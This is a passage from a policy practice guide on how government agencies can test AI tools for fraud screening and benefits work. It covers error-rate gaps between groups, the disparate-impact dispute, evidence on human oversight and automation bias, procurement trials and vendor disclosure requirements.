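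Combining traits makes the groups even smaller. De Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised Amsterdam, warned the city that correcting for migration background could leave migrant women worse off, and then migrant women in particular postcodes. DWP had data on only one protected trait, so it could not test any combinations. An agency with better data can test so many groups that some differences appear by chance. Two sexes, five age bands and four regions of origin make 40 groups, and testing them all at the usual 5% significance level would produce about two false alarms even for a tool with equal error rates for every group. It is better to choose a few combinations beforehand, guided by the impact assessment, and treat any other differences as provisional until they are checked on new data.

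### The dispute over disparate impact

An agency's response to a gap in error rates raises legal and political questions as well as statistical ones. American law has long distinguished disparate treatment (treating people differently because of a trait such as race) from disparate impact (using a neutral-looking practice that harms one group more and that the user cannot justify). The Supreme Court recognised disparate-impact claims in employment in 1971, and Congress wrote them into statute in 1991.

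In April 2025, twenty days after Vought issued M-25-21, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop prioritizing enforcement of disparate-impact liability and to eliminate its use as far as possible. Employees can still sue over disparate impact because the order cannot repeal the 1991 statute, but the order changes which cases the government pursues.

Opponents of disparate-impact liability argue that unequal outcomes don't prove wrongdoing, since groups can differ in ways that matter to the decision. They say the threat of lawsuits will lead employers and agencies to adjust results by race or sex until the numbers match, which is itself discrimination against individuals. Supporters answer that people's intent is hard to prove and software has no intent. They argue that without a test based on effects, an agency could keep using a needlessly harmful tool as long as nobody meant harm.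 They also point out that the law allows a practice with unequal effects if its user can show a good reason for it.

Amsterdam's reweighting can be seen as removing a bias that past investigations had put into the data, or as giving an application a different weight because of the applicant's nationality. European law is closer to the first view because it recognises indirect discrimination, and British public bodies must have due regard to equality when they design a system. Neither the European law nor the British duty sets a numerical limit.

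M-25-21 leaves room for both. The impact assessment must still cover civil rights, but the memo no longer tells agencies to compare a system's performance between groups. One official could conclude that nobody can assess civil rights effects without comparing error rates. Another could read the duty as covering only unlawful discrimination, and, following the April order, look no further than whether the tool uses race or sex as an input. (OMB's later purchasing memo on "unbiased AI" doesn't help, because it uses the word for ideological slant in a chatbot's answers.)

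A practice guide can avoid part of this dispute by setting requirements for errors instead of outcomes. Requiring a tool to flag the same share of each group commits the guide to the view that groups should have equal results. The guide could instead require that the tool wrongly flag no more than 2% of honest claimants in any main group, which protects each honest person from a bad tool without setting a quota. This limit isn't wholly neutral, because the agency must collect data on traits that some people think the government should ignore, and if the tool fails the test, somebody will be under pressure to close the gap.

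For the fraud screen, the guide would specify the false positive rate as the deciding measure, because the harm at issue is a wrongly flagged family going without money for six weeks. Alongside it, the agency would publish the selection-rate ratio, miss rate and precision for each group, and the same figures for its investigators. If the screen failed the test for a group, staff would look for the cause, such as an address field that makes shelter residents look like a fraud ring, and fix it for everyone before considering any adjustment by group.

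A hiring tool needs a different measure, because the harm is that a suitable applicant doesn't get an interview. The guide would specify the miss rate, which is the share of suitable applicants the tool ranks too low to be interviewed. To measure it, specialists who can't see the tool's ranking would have to rate a random sample of all applications, including those ranked lowest.

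## Testing whether human review catches the system's mistakes

A tool that passes its tests will still make mistakes, and many rules rely on a person to catch them. Vought requires human oversight "suitable for high-impact use cases" but doesn't say what share of the mistakes reviewers must catch or how many cases one reviewer may handle. An agency could argue that one official approving 300 outputs a day is suitable oversight.

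Suppose the fraud-screening agency chooses the low cut-off, which produces 11,600 flags a year, 9,800 of them wrong, and has a reviewer read each flagged claim before the payment stops. If reviewers clear 70% of the wrong flags, 2,940 honest people are still wrongly pursued. That is 3% of honest claims, so the agency would exceed its 2% limit even though reviewers catch most of the errors.

### What reviewers need

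Reviewers need enough time to read each file carefully. This agency's reviewers would receive about 46 flags on each of 250 working days. If a careful reading takes 40 minutes and each reviewer can spend six hours a day on it, the agency needs more than five reviewers. With two, each file gets about 15 minutes. An article in The Parliament Magazine, which argued that the EU's AI Act should require tests of human oversight, gave the extreme example of the self-driving car that killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018, which alerted its driver 0.2 seconds before the collision.

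Extra time doesn't guarantee better review, though. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that pathology experts in an experiment replaced a correct judgment with the software's wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments, about 7%. Time pressure seemed to make the errors larger but not more frequent.

Reviewers also need information to check the output against, because someone who sees only a score of 87 has no grounds for disagreeing with it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that when they make each decision, reviewers should see the system's confidence level, what drove its output and what its limits are. It adds that reviewers must know they may override the system, and that overriding it must not damage their careers when managers judge them on how many cases they close.

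Something as small as an extra form can discourage reviewers from disagreeing with a system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions and were less likely to correct a wrong one when doing so took more effort. An agency that asks for written reasons only when a reviewer disagrees therefore makes it easier to agree.

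### Green's argument and the replies

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) argues that these policies assume an ability to oversee algorithms that people often lack. Of the 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies it reviews, 20 restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, 14 stress officials' discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human input.

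An agency can get round a ban on solely automated decisions by having someone rubber-stamp the output. Giving reviewers real discretion often doesn't help either. In most of the research Green cites, people were bad at telling which recommendations to reject. American judges, for example, frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants and detained them instead. Explaining a wrong output can make people trust it more. Training reduces automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine despite contrary evidence, but does not eliminate it.

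Green thinks reviewers miss mistakes partly because of the task itself. An agency buys a tool because it predicts better than the staff, then asks the same staff to spot the tool's bad predictions, which is harder than making predictions themselves.

Green also objects that promising human review makes a faulty tool look safe and shifts the blame to junior staff. After Detroit police arrested a man based on a wrong facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, although he had admitted the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green would require an agency to produce evidence that its form of oversight works, and to get public review and approval, before it adopts a tool.

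One reply is that much of the evidence for automation bias comes from people who aren't experts in the task. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that detected the bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used online workers, paid by the task, who had no stake or expertise in the questions they were given, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. Studies of experts doing their usual kind of work found much weaker evidence of the bias, or none.

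Another reply is that agencies can design oversight better. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, agree that oversight fails easily and can create an illusion of control, but they set out the staff, tools, time and responsibilities it needs. They would judge oversight by whether it reduces harm, so they largely accept Green's demand for evidence.

### Child-protection workers who overrode the score

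The best-known field evidence against Green's general claim comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where hotline workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a model that scored most reports from 1 to 20. The highest-risk reports carried a "mandatory" label, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to leave one uninvestigated. The county later discovered that a fault had fed the model wrong inputs, often zeros, so workers had seen some wrong scores.

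*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores that workers saw with those the model should have given. Workers sent investigators in 66% of all cases labelled mandatory, but in 57% of those that should not have had the label. They were better at noticing scores that were too low. When the displayed score was 11 to 15, they chose to investigate almost 60% of the cases that should have scored higher and around 30% of the others. They seem to have chosen well, since social workers went on to offer services in more than half of the investigated cases whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the others.

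The workers could hear the caller's account and look up the county's own records, which still held the correct data. They had learned the job before the tool arrived, and it is unclear whether later recruits would do as well. Most of the scoring errors were small. The study counted a displayed score as wrong only if it differed from the model's corrected score, which could itself have been a bad prediction.

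A randomised trial avoids that last problem by measuring what happened to the children. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) studied 4,681 referrals in another American county, where teams of about five social workers decided which families to investigate. For a randomly chosen share of families, the teams could consult a risk score. Children in those families had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injury, although the teams investigated no more families overall. The teams did not simply follow the score, and Grimon and Mills estimate that they probably did better than the algorithm would have alone. That estimate comes from modelling, because the county could not legally let the algorithm decide.

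Both counties gave workers information that was not in the score, and workers in the trial also discussed each family in a group. Those conditions don't help much against bias, because reviewers can't see a pattern across thousands of cases by reading a single file. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with either fair or biased AI recommendations. The professionals followed the recommendations in 55% of cases, whether they were fair or biased. The EU Policy Lab (2025), part of the European Commission, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. Agencies therefore can't rely on human review instead of comparing error rates between groups.

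### Wrong answers from language models

A language model gives its user a fluent answer, which can be harder to doubt than a number. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) tested this with 125 caseworkers from non-profits in Los Angeles who help people claim food benefits. Each caseworker answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the rules. A control group of 31 worked unaided, while the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion with each question. The researchers had selected the suggestions in advance from language models' output and controlled how many were wrong, so each caseworker's chatbot was between 53% and 100% accurate.

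The control group got 49% of the questions right. Caseworkers with the most accurate chatbots got 76%. But on the 35 questions for which some caseworkers saw a wrong suggestion, the results depended heavily on what the chatbot had suggested:

| Questions | No suggestion | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 35 | 38% right | 73% right | 18.5% right |
| Easy (4) | 75% | 85% | 30% |
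| Hard (20) | 22% | 68% | 13% |

On the easy questions, a wrong suggestion misled many caseworkers who would probably have been right on their own. Caseworkers also rejected good advice. Even with a chatbot that was always correct, they got only 65% of the hard questions right. They couldn't tell good chatbots from bad ones, since the correlation between their chatbot's perceived and actual accuracy was 0.04.

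These caseworkers had less information to check the advice against than the hotline workers in Allegheny County. The researchers asked them not to use search engines or other tools, and about half of the questions were unlike their daily work. Over a third failed a check on whether they were reading carefully, though caseworkers in a busy office may be similarly inattentive.

Gosciak and colleagues suggest that chatbots could quote the relevant policy so that caseworkers can verify an answer. That could help, but it could also make a wrong answer more persuasive. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions, then saw a language model's answer with its sources and could revise their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. After seeing the model's answers, they corrected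 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

When the model was wrong and the physician had been right, physicians who thought that no citation supported the model's answer kept their own in 23 of 25 cases. Physicians who thought that at least one citation supported it kept their own in only 8 of 23 cases, so most of the time they changed a right answer to a wrong one. The numbers are small, and questions with misleading sources may have been harder. Still, these errors occurred even though the physicians were specialists and had written down their own answer first, a precaution that Green considers promising.

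### The inserted-error test

An agency can measure what share of flagged errors its own reviewers correct instead of assuming it. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of food-benefit checks, assumes that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors the software flags. If staff check only flagged cases, 21 jurisdictions reach the study's target when reviewers correct all of these errors, but only 17 do when reviewers correct 60%.

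The test works by planting outputs that the agency knows to be wrong among the reviewers' ordinary cases. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which deals with software development, uses the share of planted faults that reviewers catch as a measure of whether review works. For the fraud screen, the agency could proceed as follows:

1. Take claims whose truth investigators have already established. Investigating 400 claims flagged at the low cut-off would yield about 340 wrong flags and 60 correct ones.
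2. Put 200 of the wrong flags and all 60 correct ones into the review queue during the shadow test. Tell reviewers that the agency plants cases, but not which ones.
3. Count how many wrong flags the reviewers clear, which gives the detection rate, and how many correct flags they clear by mistake.
4. Give the same files, without the flags, to a second group of reviewers. If they judge the honest claims better, the flag is leading the first group astray.

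The planted errors should be mistakes the tool has made, because invented ones may be easier to spot. Reviewers must not have investigated the same claims before.

Reviewers could get a high detection rate by clearing almost everything, so the agency needs to count both kinds of mistake. The table shows what different results would mean over a full year at the low cut-off.

| Reviewers clear | Honest claimants still pursued | Frauds still caught |
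|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9,800 | 1,800 |
| 70% of wrong flags, 10% of correct ones | 2,940 | 1,620 |
| 70% of all flags, at random | 2,940 | 540 |
| 80% of wrong flags, 10% of correct ones | 1,960 | 1,620 |

Reviewers who decide cases by tossing a weighted coin protect as many honest claimants as careful reviewers with the same detection rate, but they let 1,260 frauds through. The last row just meets the agency's 2% limit. In general, the detection rate an agency needs is 1 − (limit ÷ the tool's false positive rate). With a 2% limit, that is 80% at the low cut-off and 60% at the vendor's cut-off.

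If reviewers clear 140 of the 200 planted wrong flags, the true detection rate could be between about 63% and 76%, so between 2,400 and 3,600 honest people would still be pursued each year. For the agency to be 95% confident that the true rate is at least 80%, reviewers would have to clear about 170. Sixty correct flags give only a rough estimate of how often reviewers clear flags that were correct, so the agency should add confirmed frauds from earlier years to the test.

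The test has two limits. First, it covers only the outputs that reach a reviewer, and *Beyond accuracy* (2026) points out that oversight depends on which outputs those are. At the low cut-off the tool misses 200 frauds, and reviewers won't see any of them unless the agency adds some unflagged claims to the queue. Second, the test needs cases with an agreed answer. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) notes that in hiring, for instance, people can disagree about what a fair result would have been, which makes it hard to prove that software swayed the reviewer. An agency can therefore test whether reviewers notice that the software has misread a candidate's degree, but it can't use cases where the candidate's merit is a matter of opinion.

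### Putting review into a tender

A vendor's interface can make disagreement quick or painful, so the agency has to think about review before it buys. Abbasi, Mikkonen and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements*, argue that public bodies usually leave this to the vendor. They sort the requirements that a tender could contain into five groups:

- explanations: what the system must explain, to whom and when;
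- control: where a person must confirm an output, and how to override or suspend the system;
- competence and workload: training, clear warnings, and limits on mental effort when time is short;
- traceability: records of inputs, outputs, decisions and model versions;
- predictability: approval of updates and notice of changes in behaviour.

One example is a clause requiring the system to let an official override every recommendation and to log both the recommendation and the final decision. Another proposal is to run acceptance tests in which representative users work through realistic scenarios.

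The study takes its categories from earlier literature. It did not examine real tenders or test whether such clauses improve decisions, and it specifies no numerical requirements. A vendor could satisfy the override clause by providing a button that reviewers don't have time to use. The acceptance test is the natural place to plant errors, because it would show whether reviewers using this interface catch them.

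### When there are too few reviewers

Some officials doubt that they can staff this kind of review at all. Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Agriculture Department, told a conference in October 2026 that cuts to staff and contract support had made keeping a human in the loop "untenable" (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). He would let AI agents work and report back, but only with minimal privileges and on networks that the agency has analysed and continuously monitors. At the same event, Ajay Phogat, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection, favoured keeping humans in the loop and compared the alternative to handing a child a gun.

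Rojas may well be right about the staffing, and his safeguards suit an agent on a computer network. They limit what the agent can reach, but a benefits office wouldn't learn from them that a family's payment had stopped by mistake. An office that cannot staff the review should not count it as a safeguard. Such an office could instead use the fraud screen's high cut-off, which produces 2,370 flags a year, or between nine and ten a day. One reviewer could nearly keep up with those, and the tool would meet the 2% limit without any review.

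A practice guide could allow an agency to count human review towards its error limit only at the rate its own test has demonstrated. For the fraud screen at the low cut-off, the guide would require reviewers to clear at least 80% of planted wrong flags, judged by the lower end of the range, and no more than 10% of correct ones. It would cap the workload at nine files per reviewer per day. When more files arrive than reviewers can handle within that cap, the agency would have to raise the cut-off or pay the waiting claims rather than shorten the reviews.

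Training would include cases that the tool got wrong and regular practice on unscored files, so that reviewers stay able to judge a claim themselves. The system would log each flag, the reviewer's decision, the reason and the time taken, and would ask for a reason whether or not the reviewer agreed with the flag. About 84% of flags are wrong at the low cut-off, so a log showing that reviewers cleared only 5% of all flags would mean they were not really checking.

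## Getting test evidence before a contract is signed

Most of these tests need the vendor's cooperation, which the vendor has most reason to give while it still wants the sale. Before signing, the fraud-screening agency can set the terms of a test and go to a rival if the vendor refuses. After signing, switching is harder because the agency has set a launch date and trained staff, and the contract may not oblige the vendor to help with testing.

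Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, interviewed 19 employees who oversee AI purchases in seven US cities. Several regretted the terms they had negotiated only after the system had caused harm, and cities often did not renegotiate. One city discovered that its contract entitled it to five support calls. Cities also had to sign a contract before they could use systems that vendors kept behind a paywall.

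Getting test evidence before signing helps only if somebody has the authority to refuse the purchase. In one city that required an AI review before any purchase, the IT director turned a product down when the vendor called basic information about its model's performance "proprietary". In other cities the reviewers had no say in the final decision, and many purchases went ahead even though the vendor had failed to meet the city's standards.

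### What M-25-22 requires before award

OMB issued a companion memo on buying AI, M-25-22, on the same day as M-25-21. OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) covers contracts whose tenders opened from the end of September 2025. Before awarding one, a federal agency has to work through these steps, some of them only recommended:

1. Form a team with expertise in fields such as purchasing, data, privacy and law, and have it list the risks.
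2. Decide provisionally, as far as practicable, whether the system is likely to have high-impact uses.
3. Research the market and, where practicable, watch demonstrations in conditions close to real use.
4. Disclose any likely high-impact use in the tender, when practicable, and warn vendors what documents the agency will need from them.
5. Test the proposed products "to the greatest extent practicable".
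6. Check the proposals for new risks before choosing one.

The fifth step is mandatory, but OMB does not specify how many cases to use, whether competing vendors have to take the same test, or whether the results affect who wins. OMB also requires agencies to use their own data for independent evaluations, and says the vendor should not have access to that data. This rule is in the memo's section on contract terms, so a team choosing between bids could easily miss it.

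GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) lists testing before a contract is awarded among the steps agencies "are encouraged" to take. GAO examined 13 purchases at four agencies, too few to represent the whole government. Officials at all four had trouble deciding how to test AI. At the Department of Veterans Affairs, a team buying software to help assess benefit claims struggled to write criteria for choosing a vendor because it had too few technical experts.

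### From the problem to the tender

The fraud-screening agency would do better to describe the result it wants than to advertise for an AI fraud tool, because vendors will offer what it asks for. OMB strongly encourages this approach. The agency wants to find more fraud than its investigators do now, without flagging more than 2% of honest claims. Its staff can manage 3,000 investigations a year, but it keeps 600 for claims that the tool did not flag, which leaves 2,400 for meeting this goal. One of its analysts can then enter a simple points formula as a competitor. If the formula does nearly as well as the best product, the agency can use it and save the licence fee.

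Existing customers are the most useful people to call during market research, because they can say what error rates they measured on their own cases and whether they still use the product. Sales demonstrations are a poor substitute. Johnson and colleagues found that sales representatives strongly influenced what cities believed about AI, and one team bought a chatbot without discussing with the vendor the possibility that it might give wrong answers.

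The tender should include the whole test plan: the data each tool will receive, the number of claims it may flag, the limits that disqualify it, and the formula that turns results into points. Every finalist gets the same practice file, perhaps 5,000 claims from an earlier year, so it can fit its software to the agency's data. If a vendor asks a question, the agency sends the answer to all of them.

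When the product doesn't exist yet, the agency has nothing to test. The officials behind Maven, a military system that searches imagery for potential targets, told GAO that they gave several vendors relatively small contracts and tested the results before committing to larger ones. A benefits agency could pay for two prototypes in the same way.

### What vendors disclose on paper

For language models, federal agencies must also ask for documents. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), known as M-26-04, carries out President Trump's order against "woke AI". It requires models to be truthful and ideologically neutral, and agencies must request four items from the vendor:

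- an acceptable use policy;
- a model, system or data card, which typically summarises the training, the known risks and some benchmark scores;
- guides and other resources for users;
- a way for users to report output that breaks the two principles.

Under the OMB memo, an agency that wants more assurance may ask a vendor for its own bias tests and an explanation of how it ran them, more benchmark scores, the standing instructions the model follows, and details of any changes a reseller has made. The memo expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

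All of this comes from the vendor, and the memo does not require the agency to test anything itself. Hickok (2026) criticises the memo for allowing vendors to evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. In OMB's defence, the request imposes little burden, a reseller may have nothing else to give, and the duty to test under M-25-22 still applies. But a model card describes a general-purpose model, not the chatbot the agency would build on it.

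The best evidence on such paperwork comes from the AI FactSheet, a form with 23 open questions for vendors. The GovAI Coalition, a group of US state and local governments, wrote the form. Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, scored 39 completed forms on a three-point scale and interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public bodies.

Vendors were best at explaining what their products were for, with 16 of the 39 forms getting the top score. On training data, 22 forms got the lowest score. One vendor wrote only that it had collected its data "with proprietary methods". Twenty-one forms contained no performance results, though 18 of those listed a measure without a figure. None of the evaluations vendors reported used a public dataset, so a buyer could not compare two products on the same cases. In one form, the vendor claimed 90% accuracy "based on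 internal testing". In another, the vendor reported that the product cut the time staff spent writing reports by 70 to 90%, which helps a buyer estimate savings but not errors.

Many vendors treated the form as marketing. The coalition publishes completed forms in a searchable registry, and one vendor hoped to "maximize the eyeballs" on its entry. Vendors also had reasons to withhold information. Competitors could obtain their answers through public-records laws, which worried small firms most. Companies that build on another firm's model often don't know what went into it.

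These vendors had chosen to deal with the coalition, so others may disclose even less. The researchers did not soften the scores, though they volunteered with the coalition and partnered with its leaders, which might have made their conclusions gentler.

They respond to the poor results by saying that a form can open a useful dialogue. If a vendor writes that it controls bias through "a mandatory human review process", an official can ask who does the reviewing and what they check. One official described a vendor that trusted the city enough to give an imperfect answer, so the two could improve the system together. This is a fair reason to use the form early on, but officials can't learn a system's error rate from a good relationship with its vendor. Kuehnert and colleagues advise the coalition not to certify products based on the forms alone, and suggest adding audits, pilots or tests.

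Better figures would solve only part of the problem. A privacy specialist told Johnson and colleagues that the city asked vendors for their R-squared value, a measure of how closely a model fits its data, but had no way to judge whether the answer was good. The fraud-screening agency should therefore use documents only to decide which vendors enter the trial, and select the winner based on the trial results.

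### A trial on held-back claims

For the trial, the agency could proceed as follows:

1. An office outside the fraud programme takes the 100,000 claims from the most recent year and restores each file to the state it was in when the claim arrived. No vendor has seen these claims.
2. Each finalist installs its software on a computer system that the agency controls. The agency then locks the version and shuts the vendor out.
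3. Each tool scores every claim once and flags the 2,400 with the highest scores.
4. Investigators check a random sample of the flagged claims without knowing which tool flagged them.

Every tool flags the same number of claims, so the agency can rank the tools by how many frauds each one finds. Each extra fraud among the 2,400 flagged claims also means one fewer honest family waiting for money. Because every tool is tested on the same 2,000 frauds, the one that finds the most has the lowest miss rate. The agency can therefore compare miss rates without searching the claims that no tool flagged.

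Suppose the finalists are tools A and B. Both flag the same 1,400 claims, and each flags another 1,000 that the other does not. The shared claims can't show which tool finds more fraud, so most of the investigations should go to the claims only one tool flagged. The agency checks 200 of the 1,000 that only A flagged and finds 54 frauds, then checks 200 of the 1,000 that only B flagged and finds 24. Across each full set of 1,000, that is about 270 frauds against 120, so A finds about 150 more a year, give or take 75. If the agency had instead drawn a separate sample of 400 from each tool's full list, it could have needed twice as many investigations and would have had about twice the margin of error.

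The agency also checks 100 of the shared claims to see whether the tools meet its limit. If 45 are fraudulent, the shared group contains about 630 frauds, which brings A's total to 900 and B's to 750. A would then hold up 1,500 honest claimants, or 1.5%. Allowing for sampling error, the figure is unlikely to exceed 1.7%. The trial takes 500 investigations, about two months' work for the present staff. Checking the limit for each main group of claimants would take more investigations.

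Some vendors' software runs only on their own servers, and privacy law may stop the agency from sending them real claims. OMB asks agencies to consider building a test environment on their own networks, and to involve privacy officials before the tender opens. Otherwise, the agency could replace names, addresses and account numbers with codes. Each account would keep the same code throughout, so a tool could still detect ten claims paid into one account. Coding may weaken a tool that reads addresses, so every finalist would have to work from the coded file. The agency could not reuse those claims in a later test.

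A vendor that already works for the agency has another advantage, since it may have seen last year's claims. In that case the trial should use claims that arrived after the vendor's access ended.

The same design works for a chatbot and costs less. Every finalist's chatbot answers the same unpublished questions, and officials grade the answers without knowing which chatbot wrote them.

### Scoring and award

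The agency should exclude any tool that breaks a limit, however cheap it is, and score the rest. In the table, the tool with the best test result gets all the test points, and the other gets a share in proportion to the frauds it finds beyond the 480 that investigators would find in 2,400 investigations. The cheapest tool gets all the price points, and the other loses points in proportion.

| | Tool A | Tool B |
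|---|---|---|
| Frauds found in 2,400 investigations | 900 | 750 |
| Frauds beyond the investigators' 480 | 420 | 270 |
| Price per year | $900,000 | $800,000 |
| Mark for interface and support | 60% | 80% |
| Total if test counts 50, price 30, the rest 20 | 89 | 78 |
| Total if test counts 20, price 30, the rest 50 | 77 | 83 |

With the first set of weights, the agency chooses A, paying $100,000 more a year to find 150 more frauds and spare 150 more honest families. With the second, it chooses B for its better interface and support. Either choice might be defensible, but the agency has to publish the weights in the tender, before anyone knows which vendor they favour.

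The tender should also provide for a tie. If the difference between two tools is within the margin of error, both should get the same test points and the agency should choose between them on the other criteria. If neither tool clearly beats the investigators or the analyst's formula, the agency should be free to buy nothing.

The VA concluded late that a tool for detecting signs of suicidal thoughts in veterans' survey answers did not improve on existing tools enough to justify the extra cost. It retired the tool for that reason in January 2023, before the tool had entered production. GAO found that officials had not recorded what they learned, although the department had several other AI purchases related to suicide prevention.

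### AI that arrives without a tender

All this assumes that the agency holds a tender, and Johnson and colleagues conclude that cities usually acquire AI without one. That rests on interviews in seven cities, not on a count of purchases, but the employees described many ways round:

- Staff can buy a cheap subscription on a government purchasing card, because purchases below a set price need no competition.
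- They can use free tools, or accept donated ones.
- A city can "piggyback" on a contract that another government negotiated, often without changing its terms.
- A vendor can add AI features to software that the city already uses.

*The surprising shifts in how the public sector is buying AI* (Open Contracting Partnership, 2025), which draws on interviews with more than fifty practitioners and experts, gives a similar picture and adds free pilots, grants and academic partnerships to the list. This also happens in federal agencies. The General Services Administration (GSA) bought software to track building maintenance, and the vendor added a chatbot that nobody had asked for. M-25-22 may not cover such additions, since it excludes common commercial products with embedded AI, such as word processors.

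Price is a bad guide to the risk of using AI. Price thresholds exist to save effort on small purchases, and one procurement director described them as a way to "triage risk". But a claims officer who pastes medical letters into a free chatbot and relies on the summaries could cause a claimant to lose their benefit without the purchasing office ever receiving an invoice.

Three of the seven cities had set up an AI review separate from purchasing, which could also cover free and cheap tools. Such a review works best where staff can't easily avoid it. One city built its review into its online purchasing system, and an employee there is fairly confident of catching any AI that goes through that system. Cities found it harder to control AI features added to existing software. One stopped paying for Zoom because of its AI notetaker, but others struggled to switch off features in software they needed.

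A practice guide should therefore require that any tool, whatever it cost, be registered and tested on a few hundred of the agency's own cases before staff use it to help decide a claim. The same should apply when an update adds AI to an existing product, and the new feature should stay switched off until it passes. If the vendor can't switch it off, the agency can at least bar staff from using it on claims.

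### British checklists

Britain has plenty of purchasing guidance, but it has not made testing much easier. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Buying AI* (2024) reviewed 16 guidance, legal and policy documents available to English councils. It found more than 50 terms for benefits to society, 14 of them related to fairness, which the documents sometimes used interchangeably. One government guide advised buyers to require access to training data and information about how a model works. The equality regulator's guide suggested asking suppliers to explain in writing how they would meet equality requirements. But *Buying AI* found little practical help with questions such as how to ask a supplier for data to test.

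British checklists share a weakness with the FactSheet and M-26-04. They help officials ask questions but leave them to judge the answers. British courts have been stricter. In Bridges's case against South Wales Police over live facial recognition, the Court of Appeal held that the force could not rely on the manufacturer's assessment of whether its system was fair. The duty to consider equality belonged to the police, who had not seen the training data. A British council that buys a fraud-screening system relying on the vendor's bias report could face the same objection.

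The review covers documents published before July 2024. The British government's testing framework, published in 2025, fills part of the gap but leaves the buyer to set every target. techUK, which represents technology companies, reported in May 2026 that the staff who evaluate AI often lack the tools, training or authority to do it well. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Spending wisely* (2024) called for a national taskforce to help councils buy AI.

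### Objections to the trial

A trial takes vendors time, and a small firm may not be able to spare two engineers for a contract it will probably lose. The agency could limit the trial to two or three finalists and pay each a flat fee, say $20,000. In some ways a trial suits small firms better than paperwork does. They can hand over working software without having to describe their methods in a document that a competitor could request, and they get a chance to beat a better-known rival on results.

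Officials' strongest objection is likely to be the delay. VA leaders told GAO that a contract can take two years to award, by which time the department is "no longer purchasing innovation". Two more months for testing would add about 8%. The agency could save some time by preparing the test claims while lawyers draft the tender. The harder problem is that the vendor may release a new version between the trial and the launch, so the contract has to require the vendor to supply the version that passed.

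Vendors will also tune their products to the test. The agency gains if this makes a tool better at finding fraud in newer claims. If the tool improves only on the practice file, its results on the held-back claims will show this, provided each vendor gets a single attempt. The winner's result will probably still overstate its performance a little, because luck helps to decide which of several similar tools comes first. The agency should therefore expect A to find somewhat fewer than 900 frauds a year.

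A more basic objection is that purchasing is the wrong place for this work. The University of Bristol's *Guaranteeing public sector adoption of trustworthy AI* argues that public buyers lack digital skills and have a conflict of interest, because they want to use the AI they are supposed to judge. The argument has merit, and it is why an office outside the fraud programme holds the claims in this trial. But an outside regulator would still need test results from the agency's own claims, and the agency is best placed to produce them.

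### Sharing results and buying together

An agency that can't afford a trial could use the results of someone else's. OMB told GSA to build an online repository where federal agencies can share tools, contract language and data-sharing practices, but agencies have had little to put in it. GAO found that none of the four agencies it reviewed systematically collected lessons from its AI purchases, because no policy required it. All four agreed to change that. FEMA, the disaster agency, had noticed that a model for assessing damage from aerial images was poor at telling types of dwelling apart. Nobody documented the problem, and FEMA extended its use of the vendor for another year before retiring the system.

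Joint purchasing also gives small buyers more leverage, because a vendor is less likely to refuse fifty towns than one. GSA already runs a set of reliability tests on AI products before it awards multi-year contracts for USAi, its shared chatbot platform for federal agencies. The state of Georgia has approved a pool of 19 AI suppliers, many of them small. But Open Contracting Partnership warns that central buying concentrates decisions among fewer people, while each agency still decides how to use the products. A shared contract can also be hard to adapt. FEMA used an existing contract to save time when it bought a tool that drafts disaster plans, and then could not require the vendor to test the tool after award.

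Agencies could share the expensive work of choosing between the tools, but each benefits office would still have to run a small check on its own claims. For an office with the same number of claims and share of fraud as the invented agency, a tool that flags 2,400 claims stays within the 2% limit if at least 440 of them, or about 18%, are fraudulent. If the office investigated 100 flagged claims and found 38 frauds, the true share of fraud among flagged claims would almost certainly be above 28%, so the office could accept the tool after 100 investigations instead of 500.

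## Contract terms that keep testing possible after purchase

A trial shows how one version of a tool performed on one year's claims. After the fraud-screening agency signs the contract, the vendor may replace the model, the mix of claimants may change, and a family may ask why its payment stopped. The agency can investigate any of this only if the contract gives it access to the running tool, records of what the tool did, and time to check a new version before the vendor withdraws the old one.

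GSA, the federal government's central buyer, has put such terms into a standard clause (552.239-7001) for its own AI contracts. The terms show how much a large buyer could get vendors to accept in 2026.

### GSA's clause and how it changed

GSA issued the clause in memo RGO-2026-01 as a "class deviation", a departure from its written purchasing regulation that applies to a whole class of contracts. GSA (2026) instructs its buyers to follow deviation text instead of the codified regulation. The clause took effect on 19 October 2026, though contracting officers could use it earlier and may add it to existing contracts (Will 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). It stays in force until GSA rescinds it or replaces it through formal rulemaking.

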